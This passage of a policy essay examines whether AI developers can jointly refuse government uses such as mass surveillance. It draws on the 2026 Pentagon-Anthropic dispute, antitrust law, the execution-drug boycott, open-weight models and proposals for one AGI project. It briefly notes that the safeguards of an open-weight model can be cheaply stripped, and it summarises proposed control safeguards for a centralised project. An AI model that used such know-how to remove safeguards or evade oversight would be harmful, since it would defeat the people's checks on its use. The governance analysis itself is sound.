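In late February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing Google and OpenAI for the same permissions that Anthropic was refusing. Employees of the two companies responded with an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that they accused the Pentagon of playing on each company's fear that the other would give in, a tactic that could work only while neither knew where the other stood. They asked both managements to "stand together" and keep refusing to allow domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight.

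Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. According to The Decoder, more than 100 Google AI employees separately wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits.

For a few hours a common line looked possible. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported that Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. But he was already negotiating his own deal, The Atlantic reported in an article relayed by Hvylya, and OpenAI announced it that night. The letter had shown each company what the other's staff thought, but a common line depended on what the other's executives would sign.

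OpenAI did not accept that it had broken ranks. It said that several frontier developers generally shared its red lines, and that it had asked the government to try to settle with Anthropic. It also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk. But its contract allowed "all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had refused to permit. The two companies named the same forbidden uses but disagreed about which wording would forbid them. Because there was no agreed text, each could maintain that it had held firm, and nobody could say exactly when the common line had broken.

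Employees kept organizing after the contract was signed. By 10 March, nearly 900 people had signed the letter, and more than 30 OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees, including Dean, had filed a court brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). The brief warned that punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness in AI. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the Pentagon deal.

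Four trade associations argued for Anthropic on narrower grounds in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). They objected that the Pentagon had turned a dispute over commercial terms into a security finding without the notice and hearing that Congress required, but they did not defend the two limits. They also pointed out that the Pentagon called Anthropic an urgent risk while ordering it to keep supplying Claude for six months. If an agency could do this, they wrote, technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether selling to the government was worth the risk. Companies with very different views on weapons could agree on this argument, because they all want predictable contracts.

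Companies were much more cautious about signing in their own names. By early April, about a dozen outside groups had filed in the D.C. Circuit case, including 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians, but no rival frontier developer had.

Google's management resisted a deal for two months longer than OpenAI's. Fortune reported that close to 600 employees signed a letter of protest when news of Google's deal leaked in April, and that the company went ahead. In February, Google had withdrawn from a Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. A company that refuses one project can still sign a broad contract that covers similar work.

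The Pentagon's eight agreements of 1 May were with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX, Reflection and Oracle, though some of the companies were still finalising details. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that Emil Michael told CNBC that officials had sought "diversity of supply". Nine weeks after the staff letter, the only common line in the industry was the Pentagon's description of all the agreements as covering "lawful operational use".

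### Two rivals answer together on cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI acted together in December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Journalists then reported that the National Security Agency had asked AI companies to pause such research, which the agency disputed, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

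On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The two companies said they had reported the weaknesses to the government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said they would restrict access to the findings, keep their methods secret and move their own systems to newer encryption in the first half of 2027. They announced no pause, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making the same discoveries.

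By answering together, the companies avoided two common problems that a developer faces when it stops a line of research alone. Its rival may continue and pull ahead, and officials can use one company's caution to press the other. But cooperation was easy in this case, because neither company could win a contract by breaking with the other and the government wanted much of what they offered. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that the companies and the Trump administration had coordinated their messages to calm fears about encryption.

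This kind of coordination makes the public less likely to learn of a flaw. When two companies find the same flaw independently, either could tell the public. Once both have agreed with the government on what to disclose, one joint decision replaces two separate ones. Secrecy was sensible here because the details would have helped attackers, but officials could ask for the same arrangement to hide something embarrassing.

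### What antitrust law allows

American law lets a company choose its customers but is much stricter about competitors who agree not to serve one. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade", and courts treat some kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal *per se*, without requiring proof of harm or accepting any justification. A company now risks a criminal fine of up to $100 million, and an individual up to ten years in prison.

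The closest precedent is a 1983 boycott of the District of Columbia government by private lawyers. About 100 of them did most of the District's court-appointed criminal defence work, for $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. After the mayor told them there was no money for a rise, about 90 per cent of them stopped taking new cases on 6 September. Within ten days officials believed the criminal courts were close to collapse, and the city raised the rate to $35.

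The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, brought a case against the lawyers' association. An administrative judge wanted to dismiss it because the city itself thought the higher fees would bring better representation. The commission disagreed and put the cost of those fees at $4 million to $5 million a year. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Assn* (1990), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that the boycott was an unlawful restraint of trade and that its social purpose did not excuse it. Six also rejected an exception for boycotts that express a political message, because almost every boycott does. The other three would have required more evidence of the lawyers' power over the market.

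Developers would answer that they were not seeking money. That was the decisive difference in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), which concerned a boycott of white merchants by black residents of a Mississippi county. The residents were demanding racial equality and stood to gain no commercial advantage. MTSU's *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co* explains that the court treated the boycott as constitutionally protected expression. But the boycotters were customers, while AI developers would be competing sellers who agreed on what to sell. No court has ruled on a boycott by competing sellers whose only aim was to prevent abuse by a government.

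A safety argument would probably not protect developers from antitrust liability either. Engineers once had an ethical rule against competitive bidding, which they defended by saying that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The U.S. Supreme Court struck it down in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), holding that a defendant can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986) is even closer to the developers' situation because it did not involve fees. Dentists had agreed to withhold X-rays from insurers who wanted to check whether treatment was necessary, and said they were protecting patients. The Court found the agreement unlawful.

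The government that the developers would be refusing also enforces antitrust law. The Justice Department prosecutes Sherman Act cases, and the United States can sue for triple damages when it is the injured buyer. Under the Defense Production Act, officials can shield companies from antitrust claims if they join a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors. An administration could therefore prosecute developers for a common line it opposes while protecting agreements it favors.

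Developers can still reach a common line if each decides alone and publishes its limits, and rivals choose the same ones without any agreement. Employees can also petition, as Google and OpenAI staff did, although executives would have taken a legal risk by promising each other to do what the letter asked. Companies can ask the customer to give every developer the same terms, as OpenAI did. The Pentagon also planned a working group of developers and cloud companies, which OpenAI said it would join, but a forum that the buyer convenes is poorly suited to organising resistance to the buyer.

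Competitors can also lobby together for a law. An earlier ruling had protected railroads that campaigned jointly for legislation against truckers. The court in the trial lawyers' case distinguished that ruling because the railroads had asked the state to restrain trade, whereas the lawyers restrained it themselves to make the state act.

### Execution drugs

The American death penalty has provided the fullest test of a near-unanimous supplier boycott. Most states that execute prisoners use lethal injection, and the drugs come from companies that make them for hospitals. Executions are lawful in those states, so the drug makers' boycott obstructed a contested policy rather than checking state misuse.

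In January 2011 Hospira, the only American maker of the anaesthetic sodium thiopental, stopped producing it. The company had planned to make the drug in Italy, where the authorities wanted a guarantee that it would not be used in executions. States switched to pentobarbital from the Danish company Lundbeck, which in July made its distributors promise not to supply prisons. That December the European Union put export controls on both drugs. More than 20 American and European companies had already restricted their products when Pfizer did the same in May 2016, which left no approved manufacturer openly selling drugs for executions.

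In *Death Penalty Drugs and the International Moral Marketplace* (2015), the law professors James Gibson and Corinna Barrett Lain concluded that European governments had caused the shortage, though it looked like the result of drug makers' own scruples. Years of diplomacy against the American death penalty had achieved little, and the governments got further by acting on the companies. This helps explain why the companies held a common line for so long. Export controls bound every European seller at once, so none could gain by selling when the others would not. Drug makers also gave up almost no revenue, while AI developers would be giving up large contracts.

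The Death Penalty Information Center, a research organisation in Washington, counts executions each year.

| Year | Executions | Year | Executions | Year | Executions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 37 | 2014 | 35 | 2020 | 17 |
| 2009 | 52 | 2015 | 28 | 2021 | 11 |
| 2010 | 46 | 2016 | 20 | 2022 | 18 |
| 2011 | 43 | 2017 | 23 | 2023 | 24 |
| 2012 | 43 | 2018 | 25 | 2024 | 25 |
| 2013 | 39 | 2019 | 22 | 2025 | 47 |

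Executions averaged 46 a year from 2006 to 2010 and about 21 from 2016 to 2024. The boycott can't account for all of that fall. The number had already dropped by half from its peak of 98 in 1999, juries were imposing far fewer death sentences, and the pandemic interrupted executions in 2020 and 2021.

The effect of drugmakers' refusal to supply executions is clearer in individual states. South Carolina executed nobody between 2011 and 2024, largely because it could not get drugs. In Ohio, manufacturers had leverage because they also sold the state medicines for patients. Governor Mike DeWine postponed executions because he feared that manufacturers would stop those sales, and the state has executed nobody since 2018.

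Other states got around the boycott. Some bought from compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order in small batches, and a single willing pharmacy could keep a whole state supplied. Texas began using compounded pentobarbital in 2013 and executed 13 people in 2018, as many as in 2015.

Secrecy laws protected such sellers from the publicity that had swayed the manufacturers. Georgia passed one in 2013, and in 2016, the year Pfizer joined the boycott, Georgia executed nine people, more than any other state. The link is even clearer in South Carolina, where legislators voted in May 2023 to hide suppliers' identities. By September, after more than 1,300 enquiries, officials had obtained pentobarbital. Executions resumed the following year.

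States also changed the method. Some replaced barbiturates with the sedative midazolam, which Arizona used in 2014 on Joseph Wood, who took nearly two hours to die. Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen gas in January 2024. Three large American gas producers then barred the use of their nitrogen for executions, but the gas is easy to get, and Alabama had used it seven times by the end of 2025. South Carolina shot three prisoners in 2025. Of the 47 people executed that year, 39 died by lethal injection. Florida carried out 19 of the 47 executions, more because its governor was ready to sign death warrants than because of any change in drug supply.

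The manufacturers' boycott therefore delayed many executions and made them more expensive for more than a decade, but it permanently prevented very few. It may also have made some deaths more painful, which no company had intended. A government seeking AI can get around a boycott in similar ways. It can use an open-weight model, as states used compounding pharmacies, and a classified contract hides a supplier at least as well as Georgia's law does.

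### Who should set the limits

Many people think developers should not try to hold such a line. They argue that decisions about national defence belong to elected officials, whom voters can remove, and not to unelected executives such as Amodei and Altman. In his objection to Lin's ruling, Thayer wrote that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but can't expect to be embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations". Altman made a related point after OpenAI's deal, saying it was "bad for society" for companies to abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power.

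A joint refusal is more open to objection than a single company's refusal. If one company refuses, officials can go to another and the policy survives, but if every capable company refuses, a few executives have overruled a legislature and voters cannot appeal. The executives might be right about surveillance and then use the same power to block weapons for an ally under attack, or a programme that offends their investors. A shared limit also gives rivals a reason to meet and compare terms, which can lead them to discuss prices.

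Defenders of refusal reply that declining to sell is not a veto, because a buyer who can't agree on terms with one company can use another. Technology founders and investors made this argument in *An open letter to the Department of War and Congress*. It is a good defense of Anthropic's refusal, since the Pentagon had a replacement within hours. But it gets weaker as more developers hold the same line, because a refusal that leaves the state with no other supplier works very much like a veto.

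The stronger reply is that the law lags behind the technology. Existing surveillance law assumed that nobody could read everything the government collected, but an AI model can. The staff brief argued that without public law on these uses, the restrictions developers impose are an important safeguard (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic*). Seventeen former security officials added in October that the Pentagon had never explained why it should have the capability for mass domestic surveillance, or how it could lawfully use that capability (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). But a company that refuses because the legislature hasn't acted has a weaker case once the legislature has debated and decided the matter.

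The objection that companies usurp democratic authority is weakest when they refuse to help a state abuse its power. An official has no democratic mandate to strike opposition voters off the rolls, so a company that refuses to list those voters usurps nothing. The objection is strongest when companies refuse contested uses such as autonomous weapons, on which reasonable voters disagree. A common line is therefore easiest to defend when it is short, public and limited to obvious abuses. Companies would probably also find such a line easier to hold, since clear norms seem to weaken the excuse that someone else will do it.

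A single shared list of limits also has practical risks. Developers that negotiate one will tend to settle on what the least demanding of them accepts, and the strictest might then relax its own rules to match. If the group later gives in to a threat, all the limits are lost at once.

### Writing the limits into law

A statute can bind every supplier to the same limits, which the developers could not do by agreement. No supplier loses business by complying, and there is no antitrust problem. A statute also meets the legitimacy objection, because elected representatives choose the limits. It applies even to a government that runs an open-weight model on its own computers, where developers cannot enforce their terms.

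In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, letting autonomous weapons kill without human authorisation, and using AI to launch nuclear weapons. The first two prohibitions are close to Anthropic's limits. In late April, when Google signed, Axios described Congress as stalled on military AI. If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

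A bill on purchased data, like the one the Senate did not vote on in 2024, would close a gap that worried critics of OpenAI's contract. It would restrict all agencies, including those the Pentagon's contracts with AI developers don't cover.

Legislation is hardest to pass when citizens need it most, because a president who wants a capability can veto a bill that would forbid it, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. If his party controls Congress, the bill may never reach a vote. Officials and companies can also break a law in secret, as the NSA and the telegraph companies did for decades, so even a good law depends on someone inside an agency or a supplier noticing the breach and reporting it.

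## How independent the developers are

When there are several suppliers, it is more likely that someone inside one of them will report a secret breach of the law, but only if people at different suppliers decide separately whether to speak. The leading American AI developers share investors, cloud hosts and chip makers, and are all subject to the same government.

The earlier model gives a rough way to count independent suppliers. When five suppliers each refused 80 per cent of the time but decided alike half the time, all five refused with probability 0.56. About 2.6 fully independent suppliers would all refuse with the same probability.

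If companies act alike because they share scruples, the state will find it harder to get the one agreement it needs. Shared dependence makes this easier, because officials can exploit it. Suppose five otherwise independent developers all rent computers from one host, and officials have a one-in-four chance of getting the host to force them into line. The chance that all five refuse then falls from 0.33 to 0.25. The same pressure could also keep all five quiet, and the main benefit of having five was a greater chance of exposure.

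### Shared investors

In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported on three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. The FTC counted more than $20 billion of investment across the three and noted that each cloud company also built its own AI models. Lina Khan, then its chair, warned in an FTC press release that such deals could lock developers in and reveal sensitive information. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), in *Cloud and Competition Policy*, doubted that the findings would carry much weight under the Trump administration.

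The investments have since grown much larger. When Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, Amazon had invested about $18 billion in it and Google about $33 billion, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). Seven chip and cloud companies bought $26 billion of shares alongside the public offering. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reported that Google and Nvidia bought $10 billion each, which left $6 billion for Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC.

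| Company | Investment in Anthropic | Other business with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6 per cent of the shares | Rents it computing power and resells Claude |
| Google | 13.4 per cent of the shares | Rents it computing power and resells Claude |
| Microsoft | Part of the $26 billion share sale | Resells Claude |
| Nvidia | $10 billion of the share sale | Supplies chips |

All four companies also signed the Pentagon's "lawful operational use" agreements on 1 May. The supplier that refused the Pentagon therefore depends on companies that signed, and partly belongs to them.

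Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so the two companies can't outvote its seven co-founders to make it accept a clause. The co-founders keep control through a company that was expected to hold 50.1 per cent of the voting power, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by January 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *The FTC is concerned about Big Tech-AI startup partnerships*, and has now also invested in OpenAI's closest rival. A shareholder in both companies loses less when one refuses a contract and the other takes it, so common ownership might make investors more tolerant of a refusal. Common ownership also gives them little reason to ask the second company to refuse.

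### Shared cloud hosts

Cloud companies have more practical power over Anthropic than its shareholders do, because Anthropic needs their computers every day. It has committed to pay Google at least about $121.3 billion from April 2026 to July 2033, and Amazon at least $110 billion from May 2026 to April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. That comes to more than $27 billion a year while both commitments run.

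Anthropic also relies on its hosts for sales. Sales through cloud marketplaces made up about 44 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It warned that they might put their own computing needs first, or those of rival developers in which they had invested. A host that wanted to please the government could be slow to provide new capacity without terminating anything.

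Hegseth's designation tested these relationships in February 2026. Taken literally, his ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic would have forced Amazon, Google and Microsoft to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Outside the cloud companies, some businesses began to drop Anthropic's tools within days, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

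The cloud companies kept both Anthropic and the government as customers. Anthropic's spending commitments to Google and Amazon start in April and May, soon after the designation, and Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought more of its shares in November. This is reassuring for a developer that refuses a government demand, but Judge Lin had suspended the ban on 26 March, which removed much of the cloud companies' legal risk. If she had upheld it, they would have had to weigh Anthropic's payments against their government contracts.

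Anthropic's investors also did not adopt its position. Google agreed in April to allow "all lawful use" of its own models while it had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic.

### Shared chip suppliers

Developers can reduce their dependence on Nvidia by renting chips that Google and Amazon design, as Anthropic does, but they still have few suppliers to choose from. The buyers in Anthropic's share sale included the chip designers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, the memory maker Micron, and TSMC, which manufactures chips for other companies. In 2025 the FTC's staff had worried about "circular spending", in which a developer spends its investors' money on its investors' products. A chip maker that finances its own customers has reason to keep them out of trouble with the government.

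An American developer that quarrels with Washington also has nowhere comparable to move. In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), an analyst said that no other country, including China, was close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to make the administration reconsider.

### The government as customer and gatekeeper

Officials can pressure a developer without changing its contracts, because data centres need permits and some sales abroad need export licences. If either takes a long time, the developer may never know whether officials are punishing it or the delay is routine.

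The Trump administration has also intervened more openly. By 1 May, the Wall Street Journal had reported that the government opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to Mythos because computing capacity was short. In June, officials blocked access to an Anthropic model that customers were already using. The research firm Gartner called this the first such intervention by any government and said others would probably follow.

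The Commerce Department has put the Chinese developer Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, on the Entity List, the trade blacklist it used against the spyware maker NSO. Zhipu still produced the strongest open-weight model for cybersecurity in 2026, so the blacklist hampers a foreign developer but does not necessarily stop it. Blacklisting would do much more damage to an American company whose hosts, chips and customers were all within reach of the same officials.

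A single agency's contract can affect the whole industry. Procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman told Axios (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026) that "regulating by contract" gives enormous power to the agency that negotiates, because its terms become the administration's policy in practice. Other agencies that dislike the result then ask for exceptions, as happened with Mythos.

### The Defense Production Act

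The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president give orders to companies he considers necessary to national defence. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with it in February and then used the supply-chain-risk designation instead. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes two powers in the Act's first title.

The priority power lets the government require a company to fill its order before anyone else's. Agencies use it routinely, including for software. It would have done little for the Pentagon, which already had Claude and objected only to the terms.

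The second power is much broader. The president can make a company accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War and redirected medical supplies during the pandemic, but courts have rarely had to decide how far the power goes.

Whether the government could use the Defense Production Act to force a company to supply a model without its restrictions depends on what counts as the product. If the government only wants the usage policy removed, it can argue that Claude is the same model on different terms, which the Act's words "upon such conditions" seem to cover. Anthropic could answer that it sells no version of Claude without restrictions, so the government is demanding a new product. Federal regulations generally let a company reject an order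 for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms, but the Commerce Department can override both exceptions. Rozenshtein thought the Act's breadth arguably favoured the government.

He thought an order to retrain the model would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the act defines "services" to include developing critical technology. But the Supreme Court has been sceptical when officials claim vast powers based on ambiguous wording. A developer could also argue that its training choices are a form of speech, a question courts have not settled.

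The easier order would have been enough for Claude Gov, because Anthropic's two limits existed only in the contract, apart from any refusals by the model itself.

A company that disobeys an order under the act risks criminal penalties. Rozenshtein therefore expected a developer to comply under protest and go straight to court. He also noted that a threat alone can work if it makes a company settle.

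Having several developers gives them some protection against the Defense Production Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must find that a material is "scarce and critical" and that the military cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. That would be harder to claim about office software, when eight companies have just signed up to supply AI, than about a model with no equal, such as Mythos when Anthropic announced it. The government therefore has the best grounds to compel a developer when that developer is hardest to replace, which is also when its refusal would matter most.

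The powers are in force until 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews them. Congress had set them to expire on 30 September, but a clause in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the date. Trump signed the stopgap spending law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The act lapsed in October and November 2025, but Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, so any new lapse would probably be short.

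A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill that would extend the act to 2031 and limit the priority power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The president declares national emergencies, so this limit is a weaker safeguard than it looks. In September Trump said that the act and existing national security laws already let the government rein in AI threats (Phillips 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*).

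### Developers in China

Chinese developers are beyond the reach of an American order, but they are subject to Chinese law. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 places a general duty to assist intelligence work on every organisation in the country, including Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. The law does not show how often companies avoid this duty. The developers' finances are a better guide to how much they could refuse.

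In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese models. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, wrote that leading Chinese developers were making heavy losses and that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing helped sustain them. China's cabinet, the State Council, had ordered the creation of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Beijing had also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, a decision that would otherwise belong to the companies.

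The chairmen want Americans to stop relying on these models, so they had reason to stress the state's hold over the companies. Still, a loss-making developer that turned down a security ministry could be refusing both its shareholder and its source of cheap computing. It might claim to lack staff or capacity, but an open refusal like Anthropic's would be far more dangerous, and a judge like Lin would be unlikely to stop the retaliation. Four developers probably give a Chinese citizen little more protection from surveillance than one would.

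### A model that needs nobody's consent

The same report shows how a government can use AI without asking any developer for permission. The holiday rental company Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on American computers, and they handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) relays the committees' finding that Airbnb had not paid any Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. Alibaba could not refuse to let Airbnb use the models, and it could not refuse a police force that downloaded the same files.

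Open-weight models also remove other controls. The developer doesn't see the requests, so only the officials and contractors who run the model could reveal what they do with it. They may even be able to remove its trained refusals. The House chairmen wrote that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's latest model for a few thousand dollars of computing.

Estimates of how far these models trail the best closed ones depend on the test:

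- The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka measured how many days open-weight models took to match earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days (Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*).
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks models can finish. On jobs that would take a skilled person less than eight hours, it found that either kind of model would do.
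- In cybersecurity the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about where closed models had been six to seven months earlier (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported the result in October.

The lag limits how long a refusal can hold up a project. If every closed developer refuses, and the project needs an ability that closed models have already shown, the state has to wait only for the rest of the lag. With a lag of 93 days, an ability that closed models first showed two months ago will be available in about a month, and one they first showed six months ago is available already. By Raschka's measure, a state could run a model in early December that is about as good as the best closed models of 1 September.

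Reading and sorting intercepted messages is an old ability by this standard. A joint refusal by developers would delay a ministry that wanted this ability by little more than the time needed to find computers and engineers and connect the model to its files. That work may take longer than the lag itself, given how long the Pentagon needed to replace Claude.

A developer's refusal holds a government back for longer when the ability is new or specialised. Anthropic announced Mythos in April. According to the House report, an American developer found in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks at a level comparable to Mythos. If Anthropic had refused to let a government use Mythos for hacking, and no other closed developer had helped, the refusal would have held that government back for about five months. A government that always needed the newest model, perhaps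 to break into phones whose makers were using that model to fix their software, would stay behind for as long as the refusals continued.

The lag also depends on which open-weight model agencies use. The House chairmen recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work. If American agencies followed that advice and used Ergo, Raschka's figures suggest that their fallback would be nearly twice as far behind as Kimi. The chairmen intended to protect American networks from China, but the rule would also make a refusal by American developers more effective against their own government. The chairmen also want the United States to build competitive open-weight models, which would shorten the lag again.

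The rest of the supply is less secure than it appears. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Mozilla noted that Washington had recently debated a ban on open models and decided against it. The House committees also concluded that much of China's apparent progress came from copying the outputs of American models through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. If they are right, closed developers that got better at blocking this copying would slow progress on the open models that a state might use instead of theirs.

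If developers stopped publishing weights, a government could keep using any model it had already downloaded indefinitely, but that model would fall further behind the best closed models with each new release.

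## One frontier project or several

Consolidation would merge frontier AI development into one project, run by the government or by a single company that it supervises. Its supporters fear that rival companies will neglect safety or that a foreign state will steal the companies' models, and few of them are trying to restrain officials. If those dangers are large enough, accepting a weaker check on state misuse might be justified.

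The debate is usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, and sometimes about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

### The case for merging

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a single project in *IV. The Project*, a 2024 chapter of his series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to merge into it more or less "voluntarily", and the state to deal with it much as the Pentagon deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, rather than nationalise the companies outright.

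Aschenbrenner argues that a single project would be safer because competition discourages companies from delaying a new model. If a company's tests give ambiguous warnings, it may want three more months to investigate. But if a rival is close behind, waiting may let that rival take the lead, and the rival may be less careful. A single project with a lead over China could use part of that lead to work on safety without needing competitors to wait too. Aschenbrenner doubts that regulators could achieve the same result, because he expects the situation to change every week.

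He also thinks a private company probably couldn't stop Chinese intelligence from stealing its models. Preventing theft would take strict vetting, constant monitoring of researchers, secure workplaces and guarded data centres, some of which only the government can provide. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" already penetrated every frontier laboratory. Merging the laboratories would reduce the number of targets.

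With a single project, fewer people could cause a catastrophe alone. If there were five developers, any one of them could release a dangerous model that the other four had held back, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. A single project would also give legislators and inspectors one organisation to watch instead of five.

Aschenbrenner addresses whether rival companies can restrain a state most directly when he compares superintelligence with nuclear weapons. He argues that the US military could already seize power if it wanted to, and that courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders prevent this, not private companies with their own warheads. He expects superintelligence to be a weapon too, so he wants it under the same chain of command. The alternative, in his view, is to trust chief executives who might be able to overthrow the government themselves.

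Aschenbrenner notes that a chief executive planning a coup wouldn't need the company's staff, because AI would by then have replaced most of them. This point also works against him, because a president in command of the same AI would not need the generals, whose refusal is one of the checks he relies on. Nuclear weapons are also nearly useless for governing a hostile population, whereas AI could read people's messages and do the work of police.

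In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress could have adopted this without merging any companies, since the commission wanted long-term contracts with the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The emphasis on speed also fits badly with the safety case for consolidation, because a project that Congress created to win a race would have difficulty using its lead to pause.

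### Safeguards for a government project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) draws on interviews with specialists to propose seven safeguards for government-centralised AGI development. It takes no position on whether the government should centralise development.

| Safeguard | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Information escalation | Staff report at set intervals, after large increases in computing, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. They also get an emergency channel, anonymous dissent and whistleblower protection |
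| Pause protocols | Development halts at defined levels of risk, and either staff or leaders can trigger an emergency stop |
| Board oversight | Congress gives a board of technical experts the power to approve or block decisions such as training a new model |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Internal auditors check how the project manages risk, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint |
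| Geopolitics division | Specialists track adversaries and plan for crises, including stolen models and attempts by insiders to seize power |
| Designated verification project | Engineers develop ways to check that countries are obeying agreements to limit AI |
| Automated research plan | The board limits how far AI may run and speed up the project's own research |

Most of these guard against accidents and loss of control. The board comes closest to replacing the check provided by a company that can refuse the government, because its power would come from Congress. Its effectiveness would depend largely on whether the president could dismiss its members.

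The reporting channels would do less against state misuse. Reports would go to the board, chosen officials in the executive branch, and the project's own auditors and risk team. A researcher who objected to an operation that the White House ordered would be complaining partly to the people who ordered it. Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests protecting employees who reasonably believe that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Someone who revealed that officials were using the project to track opposition politicians might not qualify.

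### What changes when several projects become one

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, compares how one project and several projects would affect racing, theft and concentration of power.

Merging would reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much, since teams inside one project can compete too and regulation could slow separate companies. Rivals also sometimes push each other towards safety by examining one another's systems or publishing safety research to look responsible. They can coordinate on a particular danger without merging, as Anthropic and OpenAI did over cryptography.

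A single project's effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all the West's computing power could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for caution. But China might respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal American models, or even blockading Taiwan to cut off chips. A single project would probably also be more bureaucratic and less inventive.

A single project would have fewer systems to protect from theft and more resources to protect each one. It would also attract more serious attacks, possibly before it was ready for them. Some weak points, such as staff and buildings, increase with a project's size, so a very large project could be easier to break into than several small ones.

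Forethought is more confident that merging would concentrate power, for three reasons:

- No competitor would be left with the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing.
- The project would feel less pressure to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker ones.
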